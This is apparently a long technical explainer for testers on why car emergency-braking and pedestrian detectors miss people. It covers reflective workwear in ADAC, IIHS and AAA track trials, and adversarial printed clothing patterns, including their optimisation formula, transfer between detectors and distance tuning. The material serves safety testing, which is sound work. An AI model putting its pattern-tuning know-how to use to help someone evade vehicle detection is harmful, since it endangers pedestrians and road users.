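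ADAC's experts suspect that reflectors close to the ground cause the problem, a club spokesman said in dpa-AFX's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung*. That would explain why a vest did no harm while work trousers and a child's clothing did. It also fits the IIHS test, where the dummy wore strips on the knees and calves as well as the shoulders, elbows, forearms and waist, according to Auto.cz's *Automatické nouzové brzdění má problém s reflexními prvky, říká studie*. But workwear also has more reflective material in total, and the child carried a bag, so these differences could also explain the results. Low reflectors don't affect every car this way. The Forester stopped for the strips in all but one run, and the Camry never hit the dummy in reflective trousers.

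There is direct evidence that some cars had too little light. For a dummy in black on an unlit road, switching from low to high beams raised the speed reduction from 0% to 40% in the CR-V and from 30% to 68% in the CX-5. Kidd and Spivey conclude that the hardware may be too weak or the detection software too brittle to cope with the varied appearance of pedestrians at night. ADAC mainly blames the software that classifies road users, and expects that updates could fix many of the cars.

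That hope is plausible but unproven. According to Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí*, ADAC's six cars included some with only cameras and some with cameras and radar, so the fault is not limited to one type of sensor. The CLA's success with the child proves that a production car can do the task, but not that a car with different cameras could do it after an update.

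A tester with access to the camera and the detector's output could separate these explanations with a few extra runs:

| Explanation | Evidence so far | Trial that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Overexposed strips | Conjecture, with some support from the day and night results | Dim the strips with a thin cover and check the images for pure white areas |
| Broken outline | Conjecture | Put the same area of reflective material on the chest in one block, then on the limbs in strips |
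| Low reflectors | Conjecture by ADAC's experts | Cover only the strips below the knee, then only those above it |
| Too little light | Measured in two cars, for black clothing only | Repeat every outfit with high beams |
| Brittle classification | Inferred from the braking results | Log the label and confidence score of every box on the dummy |

### Why ADAC still recommends reflective clothing

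ADAC advises pedestrians, especially children, to keep wearing reflective clothing in the dark months. It says drivers see them much better, and that this benefit far outweighs the risk of a crash because emergency braking reacted late or not at all.

ADAC does not quantify that comparison, but figures from its foundation show why the gain is large. A driver can see a person in dark clothing from 25 metres, in light clothing from 40 metres and in reflective clothing from 140 metres, according to Familienportal.NRW's *Good visibility through the dark season*. A car at 50 km/h needs about 40 metres to stop, including the driver's reaction time. The driver sees the person in dark clothing too late to stop, but has about ten seconds to respond to the person in reflective clothing, so in most cases emergency braking isn't needed.

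The argument depends on an attentive human driver, so it does not apply to a car without one. None of the three studies tested such a car. Reflective workwear belongs in a robotaxi's test set from the start, because road workers and rescue crews will stand in front of the car at night.

### How position changes detection

Where a person stands can matter as much as what they wear. In *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras*, Shams, Nassi and colleagues (2025) filmed a person standing still for one minute at each position, using three distances (2.5, 5 and 10 metres), eight body angles and three camera heights. They repeated the series in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and indoors, then calculated a detector's average confidence score for each position.

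The Faster R-CNN detector scored at least 0.99 everywhere in daylight. At night, its scores ranged from 0.55 to 1.00. These are the night scores with the camera 1.8 metres above the ground, where 90° and 270° mean that the person stood side-on:

| Distance | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° | 225° | 270° | 315° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
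| 5 m | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 10 m | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A table like this shows where the detector is weak, and so where a disguise is most likely to work. If a jacket lowers the score by 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5, it hides its wearer in both side-on positions at 5 metres and one of the two at 10 metres, but nowhere else in the table. A tester who tried the jacket only on people facing the camera would conclude that it was harmless.

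At 10 metres on the map, one side-on position scored 0.57 and the opposite one 1.00, so the background or the direction of the light probably affected the scores. Other detectors have different maps. YOLOv3's scores varied with position even in daylight, and in morning light it scored 0 for a side-on person at 10 metres with the camera at 1.8 metres.

Side-on weakness is a particular problem for cars because, when a car and a pedestrian are on course to collide at steady speeds, the pedestrian stays in almost the same direction as seen from the car. Someone crossing at 5 km/h in front of a car doing 40 km/h appears side-on and about 7 degrees from straight ahead throughout the approach. Only the distance changes, so the car gets no views from other angles that might make up for a bad one.

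Shams and colleagues also mapped detector confidence on real streets, using fixed cameras overlooking Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo, Broadway in New York and Castro Street in San Francisco. They ran detectors on one frame every two seconds from 17 recordings of about four hours each, and averaged the confidence of the "person" boxes that covered each pixel. Their technique, L-PET, then looks for a walking route whose highest confidence score is as low as possible.

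The benefit to the walker was modest. With Faster R-CNN, the highest score along the route averaged 0.71, compared with 0.80 for a direct route. The average score was 0.52, compared with 0.59 for a direct route and 0.65 for a random one. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector would probably still detect the walker somewhere along the route.

Testers should not apply the street maps directly to a moving car. The cameras were fixed, so a weak spot behind a pole in Shibuya stayed in the same part of the image for hours, whereas a moving car passes such a spot in seconds. The averages also leave out people the detector missed, so a spot where it misses half of the people and gives the rest a score of 0.9 looks safe.

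A map for a car should therefore show how often the car misses a person known to be present, for each combination of distance, direction from the car, body angle and light level. It should reach much further than 10 metres, because in AAA's night runs the Camry typically warned the driver at around 22 metres. Several short recordings of different people are more useful than one long one, since a minute of video of a person standing still contains 1,800 nearly identical frames at 30 frames a second.

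### Choosing the right baseline

Even without a disguise, some groups of people are missed by detectors more often than others. In 2023, Li, Chen and colleagues ran eight pedestrian detectors on street images in which they had labelled people by age, gender and skin tone. *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* reported a miss rate about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults, and about 7.5 points higher for people with dark skin than for people with light skin. A revised version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, emphasises the age gap most.

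Those detectors are old, so their figures cannot serve as the baseline for a current car. Size may also explain part of the age gap, since a child fills fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance. Newer results for children, such as those of Ma and colleagues, are poor too, but they measure average precision, which also falls when a detector labels other people as children. None of the three track studies compared skin tones, so they cannot show whether the skin-tone gap persists in cars on sale today.

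The choice of baseline can change a test's conclusion. Suppose a detector misses 10% of adults and 30% of children in plain clothes, and 40% of children in a certain raincoat. The raincoat adds 10 points to the miss rate for children, but it would seem to add 30 if the baseline were adults in plain clothes. ADAC used the right baseline by testing the child dummy in dark clothes first. Tests of body angle need the same care in choosing a baseline.

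### Running a fair track test

The American groups IIHS and AAA drove every car at 40 km/h. This allows comparisons between cars, but if a car already hits the plainly dressed dummy every time, the test cannot measure whether different clothing makes the car perform worse. For each car and scenario, ADAC instead found the highest speed at which the car could still avoid the dummy in dark clothes, then changed the clothing at that speed.

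This reference speed is also why ADAC's results cannot rank the cars. Suppose car A avoids the plain dummy at up to 60 km/h and car B at up to 35. When the dummy wears reflective workwear, A hits it at 60 and B stops at 35. B looks better, but A was never tested with the workwear at 35 and might have stopped too. ADAC warns that the results for different cars are not directly comparable.

A car at its reference speed also has little margin, so a small delay can cause a collision. For example, a car that brakes at 1 g from 40 km/h might normally stop 0.3 metres before the dummy. If clothing delays its braking by 0.1 seconds, it travels another 1.1 metres before braking and hits the dummy at about 14 km/h. Braking slightly late is a very different fault from never detecting the dummy. A good programme tests each disguise at the car's reference speed, again at 10 km/h below it, and once at a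 speed common to all cars.

Only one thing should change between the baseline and the disguise. ADAC gave its child reflective clothing and a school bag at the same time, so the result does not show which mattered. Four sets of runs would separate their effects: dark clothes, dark clothes with the bag, reflective clothes, and reflective clothes with the bag. AAA kept almost everything else constant, but completed all the runs in ordinary clothes before starting those in high-visibility clothes. Night testing began about an hour after sunset, so the sky or the temperature may have changed between the two sets. Alternating the outfits would test both in similar conditions.

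Five runs per outfit are enough to detect only very large effects. If a car avoids the plain dummy in all five runs but the disguised one in only two, a difference at least that large would still arise by chance about one time in six. That chance falls below 5% only when the gap is at least four runs, such as five against one. Five successes in a row are also weak evidence of safety, because a car that fails 45% of the time would still avoid the dummy in all five runs about one time in twenty.

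The dummy also needs to move the same way in every run. AAA used a dummy with moving legs on a robotic platform, which is important when the reflective strips are on the legs. It started 4 metres from the centre of the car's path, reached a walking speed of 5 km/h within the first metre and kept that speed for the remaining three. AAA timed the crossing so that the middle of the bumper would hit the dummy if the car did nothing. The dummy walked for about 3.6 seconds, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 40 metres. AAA repeated any run in which the car's speed was off by more than 1.6 km/h, the dummy's speed by more than 0.4 km/h or the dummy's path by more than 0.1 metres during the last five seconds.

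Testers should report the result of each run, because averages hide partial braking. At night, with ordinary clothing, the Malibu hit AAA's dummy at 11, 35, 21 and 39 km/h and avoided it once. The Accord hit it at 40, 18 and 40 km/h and avoided it twice. Their average speed reductions were almost the same, at 47% and 51%, but the Malibu usually braked too late, while the Accord either braked or did not react at all. The Malibu may need to detect pedestrians earlier, and the Accord may need to detect them more reliably.

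The report should also state who or what slowed the car. In AAA's tests, the driver released the accelerator within half a second of the warning but never touched the brake. By day, with ordinary clothing, the Model 3 warned the driver in all five runs but never applied its emergency brakes. It slowed at about 0.2 g, only because electric cars recover energy through the motor when the driver releases the accelerator. Stopping from 40 km/h at that rate takes more than 31 metres, and the warnings came when the dummy was 24 to 27 metres away. In the three runs without a collision, the car had probably slowed just enough for the dummy to get out of the way, with 14 to 22 centimetres to spare.

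With high-visibility clothing by day, the same car did apply its emergency brakes, and in four of five runs it missed the dummy by 4 to 10 centimetres. AAA allowed the dummy to stray from its path by up to 10 centimetres. For runs that close, the minimum distance and the speed at that moment are more informative than a record that the car avoided a collision.

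## How a printed pattern suppresses a detection

Engineered disguises, unlike reflective workwear, are designed to defeat a detector. Their makers use software to adjust the colours of a printed pattern, over many images of people, until a detector's scores for those people drop. A tester can judge such a pattern without knowing how to make one, but needs to know which detector, distances and poses its makers tuned it for, because it may have little effect under other conditions.

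### What the software minimises

The software adjusts the pattern in a loop. It pastes the current pattern onto the people in a batch of photographs, runs a detector, and calculates how a small change to each pixel of the pattern would affect the person scores. It then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the scores and repeats the process with new photographs. This calculation needs white-box access to a detector, though not necessarily to the one in the car.

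Most published methods are variations on one formula:

minimise over P: E[maxᵢ sᵢ(A(I, P, t))] + α·N(P) + β·V(P)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P | The pattern, stored as the colour of each of its pixels |
| I | A photograph of people, drawn at random from a large collection |
| t | A random change in the pattern's appearance, such as dimmer light or a tilt |
| A(I, P, t) | The photograph after the software has changed the pattern by t and pasted it onto each person |
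| sᵢ | The detector's person score for candidate box i |
| maxᵢ | The highest of those scores |
| E | The average over photographs and random changes |
| N(P) | Printability penalty, which grows when the pattern uses colours that print badly |
| V(P) | Smoothness penalty, the sum of the colour differences between neighbouring pixels |
| α, β | Weights that set how much the two penalties count |

The formula uses the highest score because one surviving box is enough for the car to detect the person. Cao and colleagues trace this choice to AdvPatch, an early pattern on a handheld board. Of the three versions tested for AdvPatch, the one that lowered the highest objectness score worked best. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) instead adds up a penalty for every candidate box whose score is not yet safely low. Boxes far below the threshold add no penalty, so the software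 doesn't keep lowering their scores.

The smoothness and printability penalties help the pattern survive printing. Shrinking a detailed pattern to fit a person in a photograph skips some of its pixels, which can then keep their random starting colours. Wu and colleagues use the smoothness penalty partly to prevent this. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent of the printability penalty that keeps the pattern's overall brightness near the middle of the range and requires some variation in colour.

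### Why a pattern on the chest can remove the whole box

A patterned shirt can make the detector's box around a pedestrian disappear even when the face, hands and legs are in view. The detector calculates each box's score from a large area of the image rather than checking for a face or legs separately, so strong evidence against a person in one place can outweigh the evidence for one elsewhere. As a simplified example, suppose a head adds 2 points, a torso 3 and legs 2, and the detector reports a person at 4 points or more. A pattern that changes the torso's contribution from 3 to −2 cuts the total from 7 to 2, so the detector misses the person even though the head and legs still add 4 points.

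The pattern has to suppress every candidate box on the person. Wu and colleagues explain that hundreds or thousands of candidates usually overlap a single object. If the pattern suppresses only the highest-scoring one, non-maximum suppression keeps another. This makes a detector harder to fool than software that gives a whole image one label.

*AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used heat maps to show which parts of an image raised the person score in a roadside camera's detector. For people in plain clothes, these were the head, torso and limbs. An older pattern, AdvReal, drew most of the response to itself but left some on the body. With the paper's own pattern, also called AdvSerial, the response was weak and scattered and no longer followed the shape of a person. Heat maps are only a rough guide to what a network computes, but these suggest that patterns can work in two ways,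 by drawing the detector's response away from the body or by weakening that response.

Part of any pattern's effect comes from covering the torso. In digital tests by Wu and colleagues, YOLOv2's average precision on people was 63.6 without a patch, 48.0 with a plain grey patch and 10.7 with a pattern tuned against it. Covering the torso explains about 16 of the 53 points lost. The same pattern performed poorly when printed as a poster and held upside down, so its effect depends on particular features that the detector has learned. A tester can easily repeat both the grey-patch and upside-down controls.

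A detector's score for a person can also depend on parts of the image outside that person. Fast detectors process the whole image in one pass, and the part of the network that scores a box may receive information from all of it. This context usually helps, because a pedestrian is more likely where there is a pavement. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2019), Saha, Subramanya and colleagues exploited this context by placing a patch in the top-left corner of the image, where it didn't overlap anyone. The patch cut YOLOv2's average precision on people from 51.7 to 34.2 on street images from KITTI.

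Saha and colleagues tested a possible defence, a version of YOLOv2 that used much less of the surrounding image. With this version, a corner patch had no effect on average precision across 20 kinds of object in another dataset, but accuracy without any patch fell from 76.9 to 59.6. The tests were digital and always put the patch in the same corner. A poster on a wall moves across the image as a car approaches, so the tests don't show that a poster could hide a pedestrian on a real road. They are still a reason to record what surrounds the person and keep it the same in the control runs.

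### Shifted and overlapping boxes

Newer methods also try to move the boxes. Yan and colleagues add two terms to the usual confidence term. One lowers the overlap between confident boxes and the real person, and the other lowers the overlap among the confident boxes, to disrupt non-maximum suppression. In their tests on YOLOv5, removing any of the three terms weakened the attack.

The last term probably doesn't hide anyone by itself. Yan and colleagues argue that it makes the boxes more likely to suppress each other. But non-maximum suppression always leaves one box in a group, and boxes the term pushes apart are more likely to survive. Their main measure was mean average precision, which also falls when boxes shift or break up.

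When Cao and colleagues minimised only the overlap between the predicted boxes and the person, they reached an intersection over union (IoU) of about 0.6 and failed to hide anyone, even in a single image. Minimising only the confidence could leave badly placed boxes with moderate scores. Their method therefore multiplies each box's confidence by its overlap and minimises the product.

A pattern can also make a detector draw false person boxes on the clothing. Cheng, Hu and colleagues, in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, found small human-like shapes in a clothing pattern tuned against YOLOv5. The clothing evaded detection in 76% of images when a detection needed an IoU of 0.5, but in 38% when any person box touching the wearer counted. The detector had sometimes missed the wearer but found a tiny "person" on the cloth. Such a box might still make a car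 brake, but a car that estimates distance from box height could misjudge how far away the wearer is.

### Light, angle and folds in the cloth

A pattern tuned on one flat, evenly lit image may depend on exact colours that a camera is unlikely to record again. The random change t in the formula prevents this. In each round, the software varies the pattern's brightness, contrast, size, position and tilt, and lowers the average score over all these versions. This method, called expectation over transformation, favours features that work in many views over those that work perfectly in one.

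Wider variation doesn't always help. Cheng and colleagues made three versions of an older T-shirt pattern, with random changes in colour and noise at one, three and ten times the normal strength. Average success at distances of 3.5 to 41 metres fell from 22% to 10% and then 8%. Wu and colleagues simulated crumpled fabric by warping the flat pattern, and the result did worse than the ordinary pattern both on screen and in print, probably because the task had become too hard for the software to solve well.

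Most patterns work less well once printed, and Wu and colleagues used paper dolls to find out why. They printed photographs of people, dressed them in small paper patches and photographed the result. The dolls fooled the detector only slightly more often than full-size posters did. Since the dolls were accurate copies of the digital images, Wu and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the camera's pixelation, compression and other processing. A tester can use dolls to see how a car's camera affects a pattern before making a shirt.

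The camera rarely sees the whole of a pattern printed on clothing. From the side, a patch on the chest looks like a narrow, distorted strip. Repeating the patch all over the garment helps only partly, because the camera may see pieces of several copies but no complete one. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues therefore tuned a continuous texture, AdvTexture, so that any piece cut from it would suppress detection on its own.

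More recent methods replace the flat pattern with a 3D model of a clothed person. The software wraps the pattern around the garment, moves the body through different poses and renders it from many camera positions in front of real backgrounds. Bent limbs then distort or cover the pattern much as they would in life, but the software can still trace each change in the score back to a point on the cloth. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) chose 3D models for clothing meant to fool detectors that use thermal cameras, because the models make it easier to simulate many viewing angles.

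Huang and colleagues also simulate consecutive frames. Their formula penalises a detection more heavily when it ends a longer run of misses, so it targets the tracker as well as the detector. At a simulated junction, the longest run of misses against YOLOv2 was typically about 11 frames. That would make a tracker lose the person if it deletes people after 6 missed frames, but not if it deletes them after 60.

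Movement still weakens these patterns. Huang and colleagues filmed people in printed clothes from 3 and 5 metres above the ground, higher than a car's camera, and measured how often the detector found them:

| Clothing | Standing | Running | Walking | Swinging arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AdvTexture | 8% | 49% | 53% | 61% |
| AdvReal | 14% | 42% | 57% | 52% |
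| AdvSerial | 9% | 16% | 36% | 29% |

When the wearer walks, their swinging arms cover parts of the pattern and expose unpatterned parts of the body. Testing the pattern on someone standing still can therefore greatly overstate the threat to a self-driving car, which mostly encounters people who are walking.

Simulated results for viewing angle also need checking in filmed trials. In simulation, AdvSerial worked at least 95% of the time with the camera behind the person, but when filmed, its success against YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 dropped almost to zero at a few rear angles. The two tests varied the angle in different ways, so they are not directly comparable. *AdvTiles* (2026), which presents camouflage-style clothing, reports success above 90% at most angles in filmed trials, so weak angles may become rarer.

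### Why one pattern rarely works both near and far

Suppose a camera shows a person 350 pixels tall at 5 metres and 50 pixels tall at 35 metres. A stripe 1 centimetre wide covers 2 pixels at 5 metres and less than a third of a pixel at 35. Black and white stripes of that width are distinct at 5 metres but blend into grey at 35, where only large shapes remain visible.

The next table gives invented scores for three patterns and a plain jacket. The detection threshold is 0.50.

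| Clothing | 5 m | 15 m | 35 m | Average score | Hidden at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain jacket | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.85 | No distance |
| Pattern tuned at 5 m | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 5 m |
| Pattern tuned at 35 m | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 15 m and 35 m |
| Pattern tuned at all three | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 | All three |

The pattern tuned at 5 metres relies on fine texture, which the camera loses further away. The one tuned at 35 metres relies on large shapes, which have less effect up close, where the image shows the wearer in detail. The pattern tuned at all three distances is weaker than each single-distance pattern at that pattern's own distance, but it keeps the detection score below the threshold at all three. Its average score equals that of the 5-metre pattern, which hides the wearer at only one distance. A low average score therefore doesn't prove that a pattern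 hides people, and a tester should ask for the results at each distance.

For a car, the pattern specialised for 35 metres is more dangerous than the one specialised for 5 metres. At 30 km/h on a slippery road, a car has to respond when it is about 22 metres from the pedestrian, and the 35-metre pattern hides its wearer both before and after that point. The 5-metre pattern takes effect only after the car has had time to brake.

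Cheng and colleagues found the same conflict in practice. They first corrected a flaw in earlier methods, which imitated distance only by shrinking the pattern. In a real photograph, air shifts distant colours towards the colour of the sky, the lens and sensor blur details, and the camera's software sharpens and recolours the result. Simulating these effects raised a printed pattern's average success rate from 22% to 65% over seven distances from 3.5 to 41 metres.

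The conflict between short and long distances remained even with realistic images. In digital tests, two patterns that differed only in their random starting point had average success of 56% and 43%, with the first working better near and the second better far. Cheng and colleagues then used large shapes mainly for long distances and fine texture mainly for short ones, which raised the digital average to 73%. Chance can evidently determine the distance at which a pattern works best, so withstanding a single pattern is weak evidence that a detector is robust.

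### Inconspicuous patterns

The strongest patterns tend to be garish, so people nearby would notice them. Makers who want a more ordinary look have to restrict the colours and shapes that the software can use. This only removes options, so in principle the best natural-looking disguise can't be more effective than the best unrestricted one.

The size of the loss is uncertain. In filmed trials by Huang and colleagues, the detector found people wearing NatPatch, a pattern designed to look natural, 73% to 89% of the time, depending on how they moved. It found people wearing AdvSerial far less often. However, NatPatch was the best of the older patterns in digital tests against YOLOv2, with a success rate of 69%. Printing or a change of detector may explain part of its weak result on film. The clothing in *AdvTiles* resembles camouflage and still works well, although ordinary camouflage had almost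 no effect in the same trials.

How a pattern looks to people affects how likely someone is to wear it in public, but not whether the car can detect the wearer. Testers should include garish patterns to find the worst case and natural-looking ones to find out what a less noticeable attacker could achieve.

### Transfer to an unknown detector

A white-box pattern exploits the features that one detector has learned. Another detector may rely on different features, or combine the same ones differently, so the pattern usually works less well against it. Cheng and colleagues tuned a printed pattern against YOLOv5, and it succeeded 74% of the time. Against six other detectors, it succeeded 26% to 63% of the time, compared with 4% to 19% for random blocks of colour.

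Patterns can lose much more of their effect against newer detectors. Huang and colleagues tested six older patterns tuned against YOLOv2, which the patterns had fooled 40% to 69% of the time in digital tests. YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12 still found at least 92% of the people wearing them. AdvSerial, also tuned against YOLOv2, reduced the share of people found to 64% for YOLOv8 and 67% for YOLOv10, but YOLOv12 still found 92%.

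Patterns seem to transfer better between detectors with similar designs. In further tests by Huang and colleagues, a pattern made against YOLOv5 succeeded 87% of the time against YOLOv2, while patterns made against YOLO detectors succeeded only 4% to 30% of the time against Faster R-CNN, which has a different structure. But the same paper also reports 79% for a YOLOv2 pattern against Faster R-CNN, so these figures are uncertain. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) conjectures that patterns transfer better between models with similar internal activations, though one of its own results does not fit this explanation well.

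A pattern's strength also depends on the size of people in the training images. Many patterns are tuned on small photographs in which people fill much of the frame. Cao and colleagues found that these patterns are weaker on driving images, where people are usually much smaller. They got better results by combining their change to the formula with making people smaller relative to the frame during tuning.

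An attacker can also tune one pattern against several detectors at once, averaging over models just as expectation over transformation averages over views. Cheng and colleagues tuned a pattern on two detectors, and it succeeded 71% and 74% of the time against those two and 75% to 87% of the time against five others. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also reports large losses of accuracy in unseen detectors after tuning on two. A black-box attack can therefore be as effective as a white-box one. A tester who can't inspect the car's detector should use patterns tuned against several different models, because withstanding a pattern made against one old detector is very weak evidence that the car can resist others.

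A pattern may also succeed against a detector it was not trained on mainly because it covers part of the body. In the digital tests by Wu and colleagues, a pattern trained on YOLOv2 cut the average precision of a version of Faster R-CNN from 82.2 to 21.5. A plain grey patch cut it to 50.0, so more than half of the loss came from covering the torso rather than from the pattern itself. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), a study of aerial images, accounts for this effect by comparing each model's result with a control of the same size. A pedestrian test can do the same with a plain grey panel, worn in the same place by the same person.

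## Reading the results of trials with printed disguises

Trials of printed disguises usually report a single success rate. The rate depends on the pattern, but also on the detector, the distance, the wearer's movements and the rule for counting a miss. Changing any of these can change the rate by tens of percentage points.

### From stop signs to clothing, 2017 to 2022

In 2017, Jiajun Lu and colleagues argued that patterns made to fool image-recognition software posed little danger to cars. They filmed altered stop signs from different distances and angles, and found that the software still recognised the signs in most images. They believed that a pattern works only near the scale it was made for, so a moving car would misread the sign only over a short stretch of road.

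Other researchers then made patterns to hide people. In 2019, Thys and colleagues hid a person from the YOLOv2 detector with a printed board held in front of the body. In 2020, Xu and colleagues filmed a checkerboard shirt to learn how cloth distorts a print, then put a pattern on a T-shirt and reported 57% success against YOLOv2. Wu and colleagues tried posters, paper dolls and clothes. In 2022, Hu and colleagues covered whole garments with a pattern called AdvTexture.

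These trials showed that a wearable pattern could work, but they did not settle the argument about distance. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *AdvReal*, printed several of the older patterns on long-sleeved tops and trousers, and photographed them at 2, 3 and 4 metres. They also tested T-SEA, a 2023 pattern designed to transfer between detectors, and their own pattern, AdvReal. The table gives the share of photographs in which YOLOv5, a detector from 2020, missed the wearer:

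| Pattern | Good light, 2 m | 3 m | 4 m | Poor light, 2 m | 3 m | 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch (Thys, 2019) | 81% | 35% | 27% | 35% | 13% | 11% |
| AdvTshirt (Xu, 2020) | 81% | 73% | 8% | 100% | 28% | 14% |
| AdvTexture (Hu, 2022) | 97% | 82% | 21% | 97% | 83% | 23% |
| T-SEA (2023) | 84% | 94% | 81% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| AdvReal, tuned on YOLOv2 | 81% | 93% | 97% | 94% | 94% | 34% |
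| AdvReal, tuned on YOLOv5 | 84% | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 91% |

Lu's objection holds up well for the three oldest patterns, which lost most of their effect between 2 and 4 metres in good light, but the newer patterns mostly kept theirs. The paper concludes that AdvReal's success rate rises with distance in poor light, but the success rate of the version tuned on YOLOv2 fell from 94% at 3 metres to 34% at 4 metres.

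The percentages are less precise than they look. Most match a whole number of photographs out of about 37 (81% is 30 of 37), so one photograph changes the result by almost 3 points. The paper gives neither the number of wearers nor a result for plain clothes at these distances. The distance of 4 metres is also very close for a car, which covers it in about half a second at 30 km/h.

Huang and colleagues also filmed people wearing AdvReal as they turned in a full circle, making ten videos for each version of the pattern. The disguise generally worked best from the front and back and less well from the side, which is the view a car's camera has of a crossing pedestrian.

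### An A4 sheet and a moving car

The trial closest to real driving dates from August 2025. Cao and colleagues attached an A4 sheet printed with a disguise pattern to the chest of one person, who stood still and faced the car. A phone inside the car filmed at 30 frames a second while the car approached from 20 metres at about 7 km/h. YOLOv4-tiny, a small detector from 2020, found the person with a confidence above 0.9 when they held a blank sheet. With the pattern, it missed them for 69 frames in a row, or 2.3 seconds.

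Older patterns filmed in the same way produced much shorter gaps: 12 frames for AdvPatch, 9 for T-SEA and 5 for NatPatch. Even a tracker that waits 60 frames before deleting a person would do so during a 69-frame gap. But the paper gives only one figure for each pattern, so chance variation between passes may explain part of the difference.

The long gap began when the car was about 4 metres away and lasted until it reached the person. A gap like this is dangerous when a car is creeping forward, for instance as it pulls away from a crossing. The trial is much weaker evidence about normal driving, because the car started 20 metres away, which is already too close to stop from 30 km/h on a slippery road.

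The trial also shows why a percentage of frames can mislead. At 7 km/h, the approach takes about 10 seconds, or roughly 310 frames. If YOLOv4-tiny had detected the person in every frame outside the long gap, the disguise's success rate would have been only 22%, even though the detector missed the person for the last 4 metres.

### Clothing filmed by roadside cameras

Huang and colleagues filmed the AdvSerial trials, published in July 2026, with a fixed surveillance camera rather than from a car. The camera was 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors. The main results are for clothing tuned against YOLOv5n, a small version of YOLOv5, and tested on the same detector.

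The paper reports a 74.8% success rate for these trials. The detector's confidence fell below the detection threshold in 392 of 525 images of the patterned clothing, which is 74.7%, so the reported rate is correct apart from rounding. Average confidence was 39% for the patterned clothing and 84% in 525 images of ordinary clothing. The abstract also mentions 89.7%, but that figure comes from simulated images and a much older detector, YOLOv2.

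A disguise's overall success rate depends on the mix of movements tested. In ten videos, half indoors and half outdoors, the success rate was 91% for standing wearers, 64% for walking ones and 81% averaged over all six movements. The rate for walking is the most relevant to a pedestrian crossing the road.

In another trial, the wearer walked from 5 to 30 metres away from the camera. In good light, YOLOv5 detected the person in patterned clothing only sporadically. Faster R-CNN and D-DETR, which have different designs, were more reliable at close range but got worse further away. In poor light, the range at which the detectors reliably found a person in ordinary clothes also fell by 2 to 5 metres.

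The outdoor camera looked down at 45 degrees at the nearest point and 9.5 degrees at the furthest, while a car's camera looks almost level. In simulation, the clothing worked almost every time at angles from level to 60 degrees, so the camera's height alone is no reason to dismiss the results. But the filmed trials leave out the motion, vibration and rapid changes in distance that affect a camera on a car.

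### Drone footage and photographs without rates

*VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested camouflage designed to hide people from drones. A drone filmed one person wearing a printed long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers in different poses and from different angles and distances. The pattern was a white-box attack on Faster R-CNN and a transfer attack on four other detectors, including YOLOv8 from 2023. The paper plots the share of frames in which each detector missed the person at several confidence thresholds, but doesn't report the distances or the miss rate for plain clothes.

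The same paper compares VFACamou with UV-Attack, a clothing texture from 2025, in digital tests with many poses. With both tuned on Faster R-CNN, VFACamou hid the wearer from that detector in 93% of cases and UV-Attack in 43%. Against YOLOv8, the figures were 66% and 37%. The tests used rendered people, so they don't measure how UV-Attack performs once someone prints and wears it.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* gives only example pictures as physical evidence for its pattern, AdvAD. Some show vehicles outdoors and others show people indoors, with no success rate, distance or number of people. The digital tests include grey, white and random-noise patches as controls, but the scores average over all kinds of object, so they don't show the effect on pedestrians alone.

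*InvisibiliTee* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) similarly shows one man in a patterned T-shirt walking from a car park into a building. Pictures like these prove that a pattern can work, but calculating how often it works requires the failures as well.

### One video, several success rates

Even when the pattern, the person and the video stay the same, the success rate depends on how the tester counts. In an invented example, a car approaches someone with a patterned sheet on their chest at 30 km/h. Its camera records 100 frames between 30 metres and about 2 metres:

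| Frames | Best box on the person |
|---|---|
| 30 | None with a confidence of 0.25 or more |
| 20 | Well placed, confidence 0.40 |
| 25 | Upper body only, with an IoU of 0.3, confidence 0.70 |
| 25 | Well placed, confidence 0.70 |

Four reasonable rules give four success rates:

| Detection threshold | A box counts as a detection if | Missed frames | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Its IoU is at least 0.5 | 30 + 20 + 25 | 75% |
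| 0.25 | Its IoU is at least 0.5 | 30 + 25 | 55% |
| 0.50 | It touches the person | 30 + 20 | 50% |
| 0.25 | It touches the person | 30 | 30% |

The effect attributed to the pattern also depends on the controls. Suppose that, under the first rule, the detector misses the same person in 5% of frames without a sheet and 20% with a blank one. Of the 75% missed with the printed sheet, ordinary misses then account for 5 percentage points, covering the chest for 15 and the pattern itself for 55. Comparing the printed sheet only with an uncovered person would attribute 70 points to the pattern.

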